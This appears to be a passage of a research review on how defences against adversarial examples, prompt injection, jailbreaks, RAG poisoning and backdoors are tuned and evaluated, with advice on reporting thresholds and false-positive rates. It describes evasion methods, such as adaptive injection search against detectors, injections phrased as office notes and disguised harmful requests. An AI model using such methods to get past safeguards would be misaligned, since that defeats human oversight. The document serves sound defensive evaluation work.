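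By 2020, nearly all new defences for image classifiers came with some kind of adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one. No single attack strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

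One of these defences was a detector with thresholds set for a fixed false-positive rate. It added random noise to an image and measured how much the classifier's label scores changed, since the scores tend to be less stable for altered images than for ordinary ones. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. An adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 17%, and an improved version reduced it to 0%. That is below the false-positive rate, so the detector flagged altered images less often than ordinary ones, as in the extreme case of the normal-curve example.

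### Defences for language models

Evaluations of language-model defences have repeated many of these mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against most of them.

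Four of the twelve were detectors that screen text for injected instructions, including ProtectAI-v2 and Prompt-Guard, whose frozen thresholds did badly in *Confidently Wrong*. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. In the automated attack, a language model proposed injections and revised them using the detector's score and the agent's response, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. These are the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

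| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Prompt-Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard stopped every attempt with the fixed attack, a standard AgentDojo template, but 71% of the adaptive attempts succeeded. Many of the successful injections against the detectors read like routine office notes. Nasr and colleagues conclude from this wording that the detectors could not flag such text without many more false positives. If so, the detectors' scores separate these injections poorly from harmless text, and moving the threshold would not fix that. Testing the detectors at several thresholds would provide stronger evidence.

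Using attack examples during development did not help much either. MetaSecAlign is a language model trained to resist known kinds of injection, and its developers reported that the fixed AgentDojo attack succeeded against it in only 2% of attempts. The adaptive search succeeded in 96%. RPO, a defensive prompt optimised against known jailbreaks, failed against 98% of attempts with one adaptive method and 96% with another.

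Knowing the defence helped the attacker, but a defence can fail badly even if its design stays secret. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the agent's actions in the two runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of attempts with no information about how it works, and in 95% with full information.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the participants, because many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. But it shows that a low success rate for an automated adaptive attack is not an upper bound on what attackers can achieve.

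### Finding the strongest attack again

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the attack that did the most damage to an earlier defence can be a misleading choice of "strongest attack" for tuning or testing another. They studied software agents that control simulated robots. Each attacker is a neural network that slightly alters what an agent observes at each moment, such as the position of a joint, to make the agent perform badly. The attacker's strength depends on the settings used to train it, such as the learning rate.

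The researchers trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences. For each defence they picked the strongest 5%, or about 22 combinations, and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 with 11 in common would score 0.33. The overlap between defences was low, so a tester who reused the settings that worked best against one defence could easily make another look more robust than it is.

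The most effective type of attack also varied. The table shows the lowest average reward under each of two types of attack for SA-ATLA, a defence that trains the agent alongside a learned attacker.

| Simulated robot | No attack | Robust SARSA attack | SA-RL attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,401 | 974 | 343 |
| Hopper | 3,261 | 869 | 1,452 |

Against the same defence, the SA-RL attack did more damage on HalfCheetah and the Robust SARSA attack did more on Hopper. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per agent, while earlier work typically used between 30 and 200. In one case, they also checked whether a random sample of settings could replace the full search. Samples of 7 to 56 combinations never found a stronger attack than the full search did, though the larger samples came closer.

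Averaging over all attackers can also hide failures against a few of them. In a comparison of five agents, one that failed catastrophically against a few attackers had the best mean and median, ahead of one that never did. Andam and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the worst result, or at the average against the strongest small fraction of attackers. Athalye and colleagues similarly recommend counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% against either attack alone and 0% against someone who can use both.

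Simulated robots are very different from prompt-injection detectors, and these defences have no detection threshold, so the degree of overlap may differ for language models. But the result agrees with what Tramèr and colleagues found for images, and with the retraining attacks in *TamperBench*, where the most damaging method varied from model to model. When a threshold is tuned on the attack that was strongest against another defence, that attack may be fairly weak against the defence being tuned.

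### Whether adaptive testing settles the matter

These results support the view that how developers choose a threshold hardly matters, provided that somebody tests the finished defence against strong adaptive attacks. If such an attack succeeds, the defence doesn't protect across attacks, even if its threshold was set without attack data. Few people will care that developers tuned a defence on PoisonedRAG if it withstands every serious attempt. In the experiments of Nasr and colleagues, defences failed whether or not their developers had used attack examples.

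This view is largely right about claims of protection across attacks. A successful adaptive attack is better evidence against such a claim than any objection to the tuning data. But surviving an adaptive test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a better attacker may still break the defence, as the competition showed. An attack success rate, even from an excellent attacker, also doesn't measure how the defence affects ordinary users.

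In the table of detectors, PIGuard looks the most robust, but agents using it completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 72% for Prompt-Guard. PIGuard might be better at detecting attacks, or it might just block more of everything. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the detectors' small gains in robustness would remain after tuning to an acceptable false-positive rate. They also warn that their results may not be comparable across defences, partly because they used each defence's original benchmark.

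The normal-curve example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose an adaptive attacker can get scores as low as those of attack C, but no lower without the attack failing. A defence that allowed 31% false positives would then detect 69% of the attacks, while one that used the same score but allowed only 1% false positives would detect 9%.

Nasr and colleagues think detectors are still worth using because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The threshold determines how many of these attacks a detector blocks and how many ordinary users it inconveniences.

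An adaptive test can account for false positives. Tramèr and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 5% when they tested two versions of a defence that uses a separate detector for each image label and rejects images with low scores. With a better adaptive attack than the developers' own, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for the other. Because the false-positive rate stayed the same, these drops reflect the stronger attack and not a change of threshold.

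## Surveys of how published evaluations tune and report defences

Adaptive attacks can show that a finished defence fails, but not how its developers chose the threshold. Finding out how often developers use attack examples to choose thresholds requires reviewing many published defences and recording which data informed each setting. Existing surveys count missing false-positive rates and missing adaptive attacks and criticise undocumented settings, and one study checks released code for choices made on test data. None counts how many defences presented as attack-agnostic have a threshold tuned on attacks.

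### What released code shows

The most direct measurement is the code audit in *Where the Numbers Come From*. It covers nine intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in records of how programs, files and network connections interact. In four of them, the released code uses the test data's attack labels to choose settings or model versions. ThreaTrace and MAGIC choose settings this way, and were given earlier as examples of level 5 (settings chosen on the test examples themselves). Orthrus and Velox save several versions of a model during training and use the test results to choose which one to report. Four more detectors use fixed settings or derive them from training or validation data. The code for the ninth, Kairos, contains daily cutoffs whose origin is not documented.

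A survey that relied on papers alone would have misclassified MAGIC. The MAGIC paper describes setting the threshold on benign data to give a chosen false-positive rate, which would be level 1, but the code picks the threshold that reaches a target detection rate on the test data.

The audit measured the effect of choosing a model version, but not of choosing a threshold. It used four configurations with 40 trained models each, and a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of attack campaigns found. Reporting the final version of each model instead of the one with the best test result lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33 but didn't change the order of the detectors. Nearly all of the difference came from picking whichever version happened to do well for each model. Using the version that worked best on average for the other 39 models gave a result within 0.04 of the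 final version's.

Four out of nine is a high share, but the researchers say that it describes the code they inspected and not the whole field.

Nobody seems to have surveyed how evaluations of attack-agnostic defences choose their thresholds, but a similar survey exists for privacy audits, which test how much a trained model reveals about its training data. Auditors train models with and without certain planted records, compute an attack score for each model, and use a threshold to guess which models saw the records. The error rates give a lower bound on the leakage. This bound has its stated confidence level only if the auditor chose the threshold independently of the data used for the confidence interval. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) sorts 18 earlier works by how they made this choice. Five appear to have reported whichever threshold gave the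 best bound, without correcting for the choice, and two more chose their number of guesses in a similar way. Six used a separate part of the data, three did not clearly state their method, and two needed no threshold. The 18 are works cited in a literature review, so the proportions are only a rough guide even for privacy audits.

Poor documentation of tuning is an old problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in every one. One was biased parameter selection, which includes tuning on test data. The six reviewers could not always tell whether a paper had this pitfall, because some papers described neither the settings nor the tuning.

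### Missing false-positive rates

Kumar and Sahaym, whose experiments with edited poison appeared earlier, also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning. They report that 12 give no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses, and that only one gives a ranking metric such as AUROC. In their table, ten evaluations clearly lack the false-positive rate and eight have it. Of the three less clear cases, one gives a partial figure, one gives only the target rate, and one concerns a defence that is not a detector, so the rate does not apply.

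Readers need a false-positive rate to tell whether a defence recognises poison well or just removes a lot of documents. They also need a ranking metric to tell whether a different threshold would have helped. The survey does not record which data the developers used to choose their thresholds, so its 12 evaluations show incomplete reporting but not necessarily attack-informed tuning.

Kumar and Sahaym also list the rule that each filter in their own experiments uses to set its threshold. The table shows six of them, with false-positive rates averaged over four document collections.

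| Filter | Threshold rule | Target false-positive rate | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 99th percentile of benign scores | 1% | 0.3% |
| DRS | 99th percentile of benign scores | 1% | 10.3% |
| RAGuard | Extreme 2.5% tails of benign scores, in three tests | 10% | 9.8% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Fixed constants, 0.88 and 0.25 | None | 24.4% |
| Contradiction filter | Fixed constant, 0.5 | None | 42.0% |
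| RAGDefender | Removes the number of documents it estimates to be poisoned | None | 5.7% |

Fixed constants are the hardest to assess. Users of TrustRAG don't fit anything to data, but whoever chose its constants of 0.88 and 0.25 may have looked at attacks to do so. With the same constants, TrustRAG removed at least 99% of the poison in all four collections, but its false-positive rate was 1.4% on medical documents and 66.5% on financial ones. An evaluation that reported only the poison removed would not show this difference.

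False-positive rates also depend on how much benign data is used for calibration. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym found that DRS flagged 94.5% of benign medical documents. They had calibrated it on 199 documents, too few for a method that estimates how scores vary in 384 dimensions. With the calibration size that DRS's developers specify, the rate fell to 3.5%. Some of the intrusion detectors raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the highest benign validation score. If the distribution of benign data stays the same, the expected false-positive rate under this rule is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of validation scores. *Where the Numbers Come From* reports that thinning out one detector's validation data raised its median number of false positives from 2 to 464.

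Easy tests can hide the effect of the threshold entirely. Kumar and Sahaym compared three threshold rules for their own detector: a fixed cutoff of 0.5, one based on the relative harm of misses and false positives, and one that also factors in the past trustworthiness of a document's source. In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, all three rules made identical decisions on every document. In five of these, the first two rules were the same by definition, which leaves seven informative cases. Obvious clues, such as the target question appearing in the poison, had pushed the scores close to 0 or 1, so almost any threshold would have given the same decisions. A developer who compared an attack-tuned threshold with a benign one on such a test would probably find no difference, even if the two performed very differently on subtler poison.

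### Tuning in backdoor research

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding its trigger to a small share of the training examples, sometimes changing the labels of those examples to the answer they want.

The largest review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences is *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), which covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Researchers had tested about 58% of the defences against an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). They most often used old, simple attacks such as BadNets, and none of the five most common attacks dated from after 2021.

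After reading the papers and running some of the code, Abad and colleagues conclude that most settings had been "estimated experimentally without providing a clear strategy to choose them" in an unfamiliar situation, though their review gives no count. For each paper they recorded many properties, including whether the defender needs poisoned data, but not what data was used to choose the settings. If developers tune on attacks, BadNets is a likely choice because it is widely used. In that case, few readers would know that testing on BadNets was at level 4 (tuning on some examples of an attack and testing on others).

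Their experiments suggest that published settings often fail to transfer. They ran 15 defences with the default settings from the official code, using five attacks, four model designs and three image collections. The defence PDB kept accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10% on handwritten digits, but it failed completely on ImageNet-1K, a large photograph collection. Metasift was the best defence on ImageNet-1K, with attack success below 1% and accuracy of about 71%, but on the smaller photographs of CIFAR-100 it reduced average accuracy to 12.6% even without poisoning.

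Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. They did not retune any of the defences, so their results can't show how much of the failure came from bad settings and how much from limits of the methods. Most of the failures also involved new images and models, whereas an attack-agnostic claim is about new attacks.

The review also questions the assumption that a defence which withstands the hardest attacks will handle simple ones. Its example is a clustering method that let BadNets succeed in 93.8% of attempts on CIFAR-100. This is weak evidence because the method seems to have been a poor defence on that dataset in general, with average success rates across attacks of 56% to 95%, depending on the poisoning rate.

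Abad and colleagues recommend that comparisons between defences use default settings for all of them or give each the same tuning effort. This would stop researchers from tuning their own method carefully and leaving the others at their defaults, but it would not make the results attack-agnostic. If researchers tune ten defences equally hard on BadNets and then test them on BadNets, the comparison is fair, but all ten results are at level 4.

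Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, object to this kind of tuning in principle. They consider a defence most realistic when it is unsupervised, meaning it assumes as little as possible about the attack. Some competitions, such as TrojAI, give participants models known to be clean and models known to be poisoned, with poisoning similar to that used in the final test. They call tuning on these models "arguably a *supervised defense* scenario", because the defender learns from labelled examples of what the defence must detect. They add that a defender who has known clean models may not need a defence, since the defender could use those models instead.

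The first point is convincing when the tuning and test attacks are alike. It is weaker when defenders poison models with a published attack, as in *Pick your Poison*, and then face a different one. The tuning is still supervised, but the test is at level 3 and can provide evidence of transfer. The point about clean models holds only if they can perform the same task as the suspicious model.

Raghuram and colleagues' own defence shows how hard it is to tune a defence without any knowledge of the attack. It searches a language model's training examples for words that are much more common under one label than under the others, then inserts the top candidates into other examples and checks whether the model changes its answer. When 5% of the positive film reviews contained the trigger "seriously", that word scored highest. But Raghuram and colleagues found that the defence needed a looser threshold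 when the attacker also changed labels or replaced the trigger with synonyms. Someone who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect would have to use the looser threshold every time and test more candidates.

Similar concerns go back at least to 2020, when Veldanda and Garg's *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* identified three common pitfalls: testing against too few attack settings, assuming too much about the trigger, and omitting adaptive attacks. For example, fine-pruning, which removes neurons that ordinary images don't activate, had worked against a backdoor triggered by sunglasses but failed against the same backdoor when the attacker trained the model with different settings. STRIP checks whether an input's label stays the same when the defender blends the input with other images. With its threshold set for 3% false positives, it missed 10% of inputs with the sunglasses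 trigger and 100% of those with a sticky-note trigger.

Some defences in that study received information that a real defender would lack. Veldanda and Garg counted a defence as successful if it reduced attack success to below 20%. Neural Cleanse, which is designed to reconstruct the trigger, met this threshold for three of the nine attacks, but for two of those three it had to be given the attacker's target label. Veldanda and Garg disclosed this next to the results. Without that disclosure, readers would have assumed that Neural Cleanse had identified the target label unaided.

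### Selecting models without attack data

Settings chosen without attacks can also change how robust a system appears. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The attacker adds or removes a few links to make the model mislabel a chosen item. Many earlier studies attacked models with arbitrary fixed settings, and some used settings specific to each attack. Ngo and colleagues instead tried several configurations and kept the most accurate on clean data, as developers do in practice. This selection corresponds to level 1 because it used only clean data.

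On two collections of scientific papers, the selected models were generally easier to attack than the fixed ones. In Ngo and colleagues' example, the misclassification rate under an attack called SGA differed by an average of 15.27%. This figure is for one attack on one type of network, when the attacker alters the data before training. On a third collection, selection sometimes made models more robust. The experiment concerns the choice of the model under attack, so it does not measure the effect of a defence's threshold, but it shows that two evaluations can reach different conclusions about the same attack even when neither uses attack data to choose settings.

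The benchmark also includes an attack that changes links using only basic information about the items, without any optimisation. When the seven attacks were run on models already trained on clean data, on the three collections where linked items tend to share a label, this attack was the weakest against undefended models but the strongest against defended models in 19 of 45 settings. A developer who tuned on the attack that did the most damage to undefended models would therefore not have used this one.

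One defence, GNNGuard, reduced the success rate of every attack on another collection to 0% by deleting every link in the network. After that, no change to the links could affect the model's answers. The attack success rate alone would make this look like excellent protection, a problem similar to the missing false-positive rates in RAG research.

### What a defence reads during testing

A defence can also gain an advantage from the text that evaluators give it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested defences against jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request, for instance as code to complete or a formal logic problem. A deployed defence receives only the disguised version, but evaluators also have the original request, and some test software makes it easy to pass the original to the defence by mistake.

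One of the defences, ECSO, protects models that accept images. It has the model check whether its first answer is harmful. If it is, ECSO replaces the image with a caption and has the model answer again. Several of these steps include a slot for the user's request. Zhang and colleagues filled the slots first with the original request and then with the disguised attack. They kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same, and attached an unrelated image because ECSO does nothing without one.

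| Model and disguise | Attack success, no defence | ECSO reads the original request | ECSO reads the disguised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, code | 50% | 12% | 48% |
| InternVL3-8B, formal logic | 50% | 26% | 43% |
| Pixtral-12B, code | 53% | 29% | 52% |
| Pixtral-12B, formal logic | 43% | 35% | 47% |

ECSO significantly reduced attack success in three of the four cases when given the original request, but made no significant difference in any of them when given the disguised attack, which is all a real system would receive.

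When Zhang and colleagues changed one slot at a time, the step that judges whether the answer is harmful had no significant effect, although they had expected the advantage to come from it. In the two cases with the code disguise, where the overall effect was largest, most or all of it came from the step that writes the new answer. The model refused more often because it was responding to a plainly worded harmful request instead of the disguised one, not because ECSO had become better at detecting the attack.

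WildGuard, a separate model that blocks harmful requests before they reach the main model, gained even more from reading the original request. Attack success was 39–60% without a defence, 25–48% when WildGuard read the disguised attack, and 1% in all four cases when it read the original request. A third defence, SemanticSmooth, performed almost the same either way. It rewrites the attacker's prompt in several ways and generates an answer to each, and the original request affected only the choice among those answers.

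The study also counts the guard's refusals separately from the main model's. When WildGuard received the disguised attacks, it produced 41–45% of the system's refusals, and the main model produced the rest. When it received the original requests, its share was 99%. In another test, the harmful request arrived as an image, which a text-only guard cannot read. The system refused 91 of 100 requests, but the guard blocked none of them, and no threshold could have improved its performance.

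Researchers need to disclose what a defence could read during testing as well as how they set its threshold. Even with a threshold calibrated only on benign data, a defence would look more effective than it is if it read the request that the attacker had hidden.

As with attack-informed tuning, nobody knows how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues examined a widely used benchmark and the released code of four other projects. The benchmark stores the original request and the attacker's text in the same record without marking which is which. They found no published result from those projects inflated in this way, and the only confirmed case is the gap they measured themselves.

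## How to report settings chosen with knowledge of attacks

Most papers don't report which data informed each setting, so nobody can count how many thresholds were chosen with knowledge of attacks. The eight steps below would supply that information and show how far a result extends beyond the attack used for tuning. Five come from published guidance, and the other three are inferences from the experiments described so far.

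Much of the guidance is several years old. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* covers data splits and error rates, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) is a checklist for testing defences, mainly those for image classifiers. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts* before designing an experiment. Kumar and Sahaym add six recent rules for RAG filters.

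| Step | What the developer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists every setting, the data behind it and its level of attack knowledge | Inferred |
| 2 | Freezes all settings before using the test data | Published |
| 3 | Reports detection and false-positive rates at the frozen threshold | Published |
| 4 | Adds a result with the threshold set on benign data alone | Inferred |
| 5 | Tests the threshold from each tuning attack on every attack | Inferred, extending published advice |
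| 6 | Shows results across a range of thresholds | Published |
| 7 | Tunes competing defences with equal effort | Published |
| 8 | Attacks the frozen defence adaptively | Published |

Following the steps does not make a defence robust. The 2019 checklist warns that a useless defence could satisfy all its items, and that some of the best defences of the time did not satisfy them all.

### Recording and freezing the settings

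The list should cover every choice that attack examples could have influenced, including weights, assumed limits and rules for labelling data. The threshold may not be the most important of them. In *TopoGuard*, the choice of a weight affected detection far more than attack labels affected the threshold. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, changing which graph search a filter consulted changed the loss of accuracy without an attack from 0 to 32 percentage points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that researchers report the settings of their attacks and how they chose them, partly so that readers can see how closely an attack fits the defence. Readers also need this information about a defence's settings, to judge how closely they fit the attack.

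*AgentRedBench* documents its settings well. Its detector, AgentRedGuard, is a small language model that estimates the probability of an attack. The developers kept the model version with the lowest validation loss, then chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data that included attacks. They also counted a response as an attack only if it carried injected content and was longer than 120 characters. Without that rule, a quarter to a half of the "attacks" would have been bare confirmations or error messages, and the detector would have learned to flag those formats. The rule improves the training data, but it also determines which inputs count towards the detection rate, so it belongs on the list of settings to report.

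Freezing the settings prevents the developer from fitting them to the test results. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends separating the test data at collection and storing them until the final evaluation. AgentRedGuard's threshold came out at 0.5, and the developers froze it there before testing:

| Test attacks | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Written by the two models that wrote the training attacks, placed in four software services left out of training | 99.2% |
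| Written by GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% |
| Written by Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% |

The detector and threshold were the same in all three rows, so the lower rates reflect harder test inputs rather than a different balance between misses and false positives. The developers also trained three versions, each without one of the three main attack types. These versions detected 82–89% of attacks of the type left out of their training. Both sets of results are better evidence of transfer than the headline 99.2%.

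A freeze is easier to check if the researcher publishes the plan beforehand. The LightRAG study, which tests a question-answering system for UK building regulations, registered its hypotheses and tests on 4 October 2026, before the first attack. The registered thresholds are pass marks for the experiment, not cutoffs for a suspicion score. The defence had to reduce the attack success rate to at most 10% and at most half the undefended rate. The lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy without an attack also had to stay above −5 points.

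Sixteen dated amendments record the later decisions. They show, for example, that the author fixed the retrieval filter's operating rules on 10 and 11 October, a week before the main defence runs. The author chose the filter's weights by design and did not fit them to the benchmark. This rules out tuning on the results, but general knowledge of attacks may still have influenced the choices. The filter penalises near-duplicate documents, a common sign of poisoning, so level 2 (an assumed form of attack) is probably the right label.

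The record also shows that the author planned to test the full defence against two attacks, graph poisoning and a text attack, but ran only the graph poisoning test. Without a defence, graph poisoning had succeeded on 22 of 150 targets and the text attack on 33.

Pre-registering a pass mark does not help if the pass mark is poor. Here it was an attack success rate of at most 7.9%, compared with 15.7% for the undefended system. Six of the seven combinations of defence layers met it, but four of those six did so by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned questions. The full defence reduced attack success to zero but answered only 17% of the poisoned questions correctly, compared with 42% for the undefended system and 86% for the retrieval filter alone. The study reports all these figures, so readers can see that most of the apparent protection came from refusals.

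### Results at the frozen threshold and around it

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Kumar and Sahaym recommend reporting both, and comparing defences either at the same false-positive rate or with stated relative weights for false positives and misses. Their main results include each filter's miss rate at 5% false positives. The perplexity filter missed every original PoisonedRAG passage at its own threshold and still missed 80.9% at 5% false positives, so the looser threshold would have caught only about a fifth of them.

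Reporting counts is useful too. AgentRedGuard flagged none of 110 realistic benign responses, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 2.7%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* also recommends relating false positives to how common attacks are. If the developer in the normal-curve example tunes on attack B, and B makes up 1% of 10,000 inputs, the defence flags 84 attacks and about 1,570 benign inputs.

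The benign-only result shows what the defence achieves when no attack influences the threshold. The developer should choose the target false-positive rate for operational reasons and state the source and size of the benign sample. In *Confidently Wrong*, changing only the benign collection raised the miss rate on the same jailbreaks from 14% to 95%.

For defences that reject inputs, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. Readers can then find the detection rate at the false-positive rate they can tolerate. The curve should focus on tolerable false-positive rates, as *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* advises. Each attack needs its own curve, because combining attacks can obscure poor detection of a hard one. Saving the score of every test input, as *AgentRedBench*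 does, lets other people calculate results at thresholds that were not reported.

### A table of tuning attacks and test attacks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against testing a defence only on the attack used to train it, even if that attack seems to be the strongest. That attack is probably no longer the strongest, because "the defense has been specifically tuned against it". The same reasoning applies to thresholds. For defences presented as generally robust, the paper's checklist suggests extra tests, such as rotating images, and says developers should not train on them. A cross-attack table applies this advice to every attack the developer has.

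Here is such a table for the earlier example, in which A is the easiest attack to detect and C the hardest. An asterisk marks an attack used to choose the threshold. In the first three rows and the rows with two attacks, the threshold maximises the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Where there are two attacks, both have equal weight.

| Tuning data | False-positive rate | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B | Detection rate, C |
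|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3% | 97.7%* | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| B | 15.9% | 99.9% | 84.1%* | 50.0% |
| C | 30.9% | over 99.9% | 93.3% | 69.1%* |
| A and B | 9.2% | 99.6%* | 74.9%* | 37.1% |
| A and C | 12.0% | 99.8%* | 79.5% | 43.1%* |
| B and C | 21.4% | 99.9% | 88.6%* | 58.2%* |
| Benign data only | 1.0% | 95.3% | 37.2% | 9.2% |

The cells with an asterisk support statements about new examples of a known attack, such as "after tuning on A, the defence detects 97.7% of A". The other cells show how well the threshold transfers to attacks not used for tuning. In the first row, the threshold tuned on A misses half of B and 84% of C. The average detection rate in that row is 55% over all three attacks but only 33% over the two held-out ones, so reporting only the overall average would make transfer look much better than it is.

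The rows with two tuning attacks represent a developer who tunes on every known attack and then faces a new one. A developer who knew A and B would detect 37% of C, with 9% false positives. The last row supports the claim that tuning without attacks, at 1% false positives, gives a detection rate between 9% and 95%, depending on the attack. Comparing detection rates without the false-positive rates would be misleading, because tuning on C gives the highest detection rate for every attack mainly by setting a threshold that also flags nearly a third of benign inputs.

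### Fair comparisons and a final attack

A fair comparison gives every defence equal tuning effort or its default settings, as the backdoor review by Abad and colleagues recommends. *AgentRedBench* ran four competing detectors at a threshold of 0.5. Its own detector, AgentRedGuard, also used 0.5, but that value was chosen using validation data similar to the test data. Prompt-Guard-2 flagged none of the 133 attacks and none of the 110 benign responses, so a lower threshold might have caught some attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, the same model needed a threshold of 0.021 to reach a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. Setting every detector to the same false-positive rate probably wouldn't have changed the ranking, since only AgentRedGuard had been trained on this kind of data, but it could have narrowed AgentRedGuard's lead.

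The attacks must also be comparable. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) gives the example of one defence that stops 90% of fixed attacks and another that stops 10% of adaptive ones. These figures don't show which defence is better. If later work has broken a competing defence, the comparison should use the lower figure from that work.

The adaptive attack comes last because the attacker needs a finished defence to target. Carlini compares a defence that stops only earlier attacks to a cipher that shifts each letter by 14 places after someone has broken the 13-place version. The old attack fails, but the new cipher is no safer. For each evaluation, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and source code for reasons the defence might fail before building an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) asks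 developers to try their hardest to cover every attack strategy before they claim robustness.

A report should therefore say what the attacker knew, how many attempts they had and what feedback they received. With AgentRedGuard in place, attack success fell from 86–88% to 10–11%, but the developers replayed the same injected text with and without the detector. The result shows that AgentRedGuard blocks existing attacks, but not how well it would block text written to evade it. In the LightRAG study, the attacker was supposed to revise each passage after seeing the fact-checker's verdict, but the software logged verdicts on 355 passages and never returned them to the attacker. The study discloses this and does not count the attacker's failure as proof of robustness.

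### Matching the claim to the evidence

A claim should include the attack knowledge used to choose the settings, the attacks in the test and the false-positive rate. The table gives wording for each of the five levels of attack knowledge. The figures at levels 1, 3 and 4 come from the normal-curve example.

| Level | A claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| 1: benign data only | "We built the score and set the threshold without attack data. At 1% false positives, the defence detects 95% of A, 37% of B and 9% of C." |
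| 2: assumed size or form of attack | "The settings assume at most one poisoned document in ten, and we tested the defence within that limit." |
| 3: other attacks | "Score built without attack data; threshold tuned on attack A; tested on held-out attacks B and C. Detection was 50% and 16% at 2.3% false positives." |
| 4: validation examples of the tested attack | "Threshold tuned on attack A; detects 98% of new examples of A at 2.3% false positives." |
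| 5: the test examples | "This is the result at the best threshold in hindsight, which a defender could not have chosen in advance." |

Developers can accurately call the *score* attack-free at levels 1 and 3, but none of the five results would justify calling the *protection* attack-agnostic, because detection varies so much between attacks. If the defence passed an adaptive test, developers could also report that, for example by stating that it withstood an attacker who knew the threshold and had 800 attempts.

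Narrow claims also protect developers from unfair criticism. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* holds that an attack outside a defence's stated limits is useful research but does not break the defence. A developer who claims protection against every attack has set no such limits and so cannot use this argument.

### Objections to fuller reporting

People who run a defence usually know some of the attacks they face. It would be foolish to ignore them, and the procedure doesn't require it. A company that has seen A, B and C could reasonably tune on all three with equal weight, which gives a threshold of 1.08. The defence would then detect 99.8% of A, 82% of B and 47% of C, with 14% false positives. This may be a good choice for deployment if that false positive rate is acceptable. But these detection rates are weak evidence for a general claim, because no attack was held out. The rows that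 leave one attack out are more informative about the next attack, and the company can calculate them before tuning on all three.

Benign-only thresholds ignore the cost of misses, so the benign-only result supplements the tuned result rather than replacing it. Kumar and Sahaym show how to include costs. If a miss costs ρ times as much as a false positive, expected cost is lowest when the defence blocks every document whose probability of being poisoned is at least 1/(1 + ρ), or about 4.8% for ρ = 20. On one set of legal documents, with poison padded to normal length, their cost-based threshold reduced the total cost by 38% compared with a cutoff of 0.5. However, the rule needs accurate probabilities, which depend on the attack and on how common it is. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their detector on data in which 34% of the documents were poisoned, then used it where the share ranged from 9%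 to 75%.

Costs do not remove the dependence on the tuning attack in the normal-curve example either. For an attack with mean score μ, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

μ/2 + ln(R)/μ,

where R is the share of benign inputs divided by ρ times the share of attacks. If attacks make up 1% of inputs and ρ is 20, R is 4.95 and the best threshold is 2.40 for A, 1.80 for B and 2.10 for C. Maximising the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, as in the cross-attack table, is the cheapest choice only when R is 1, which at this attack frequency means that a miss costs 99 times as much as a false positive. A developer who tunes this way has made an assumption about costs and should report it.

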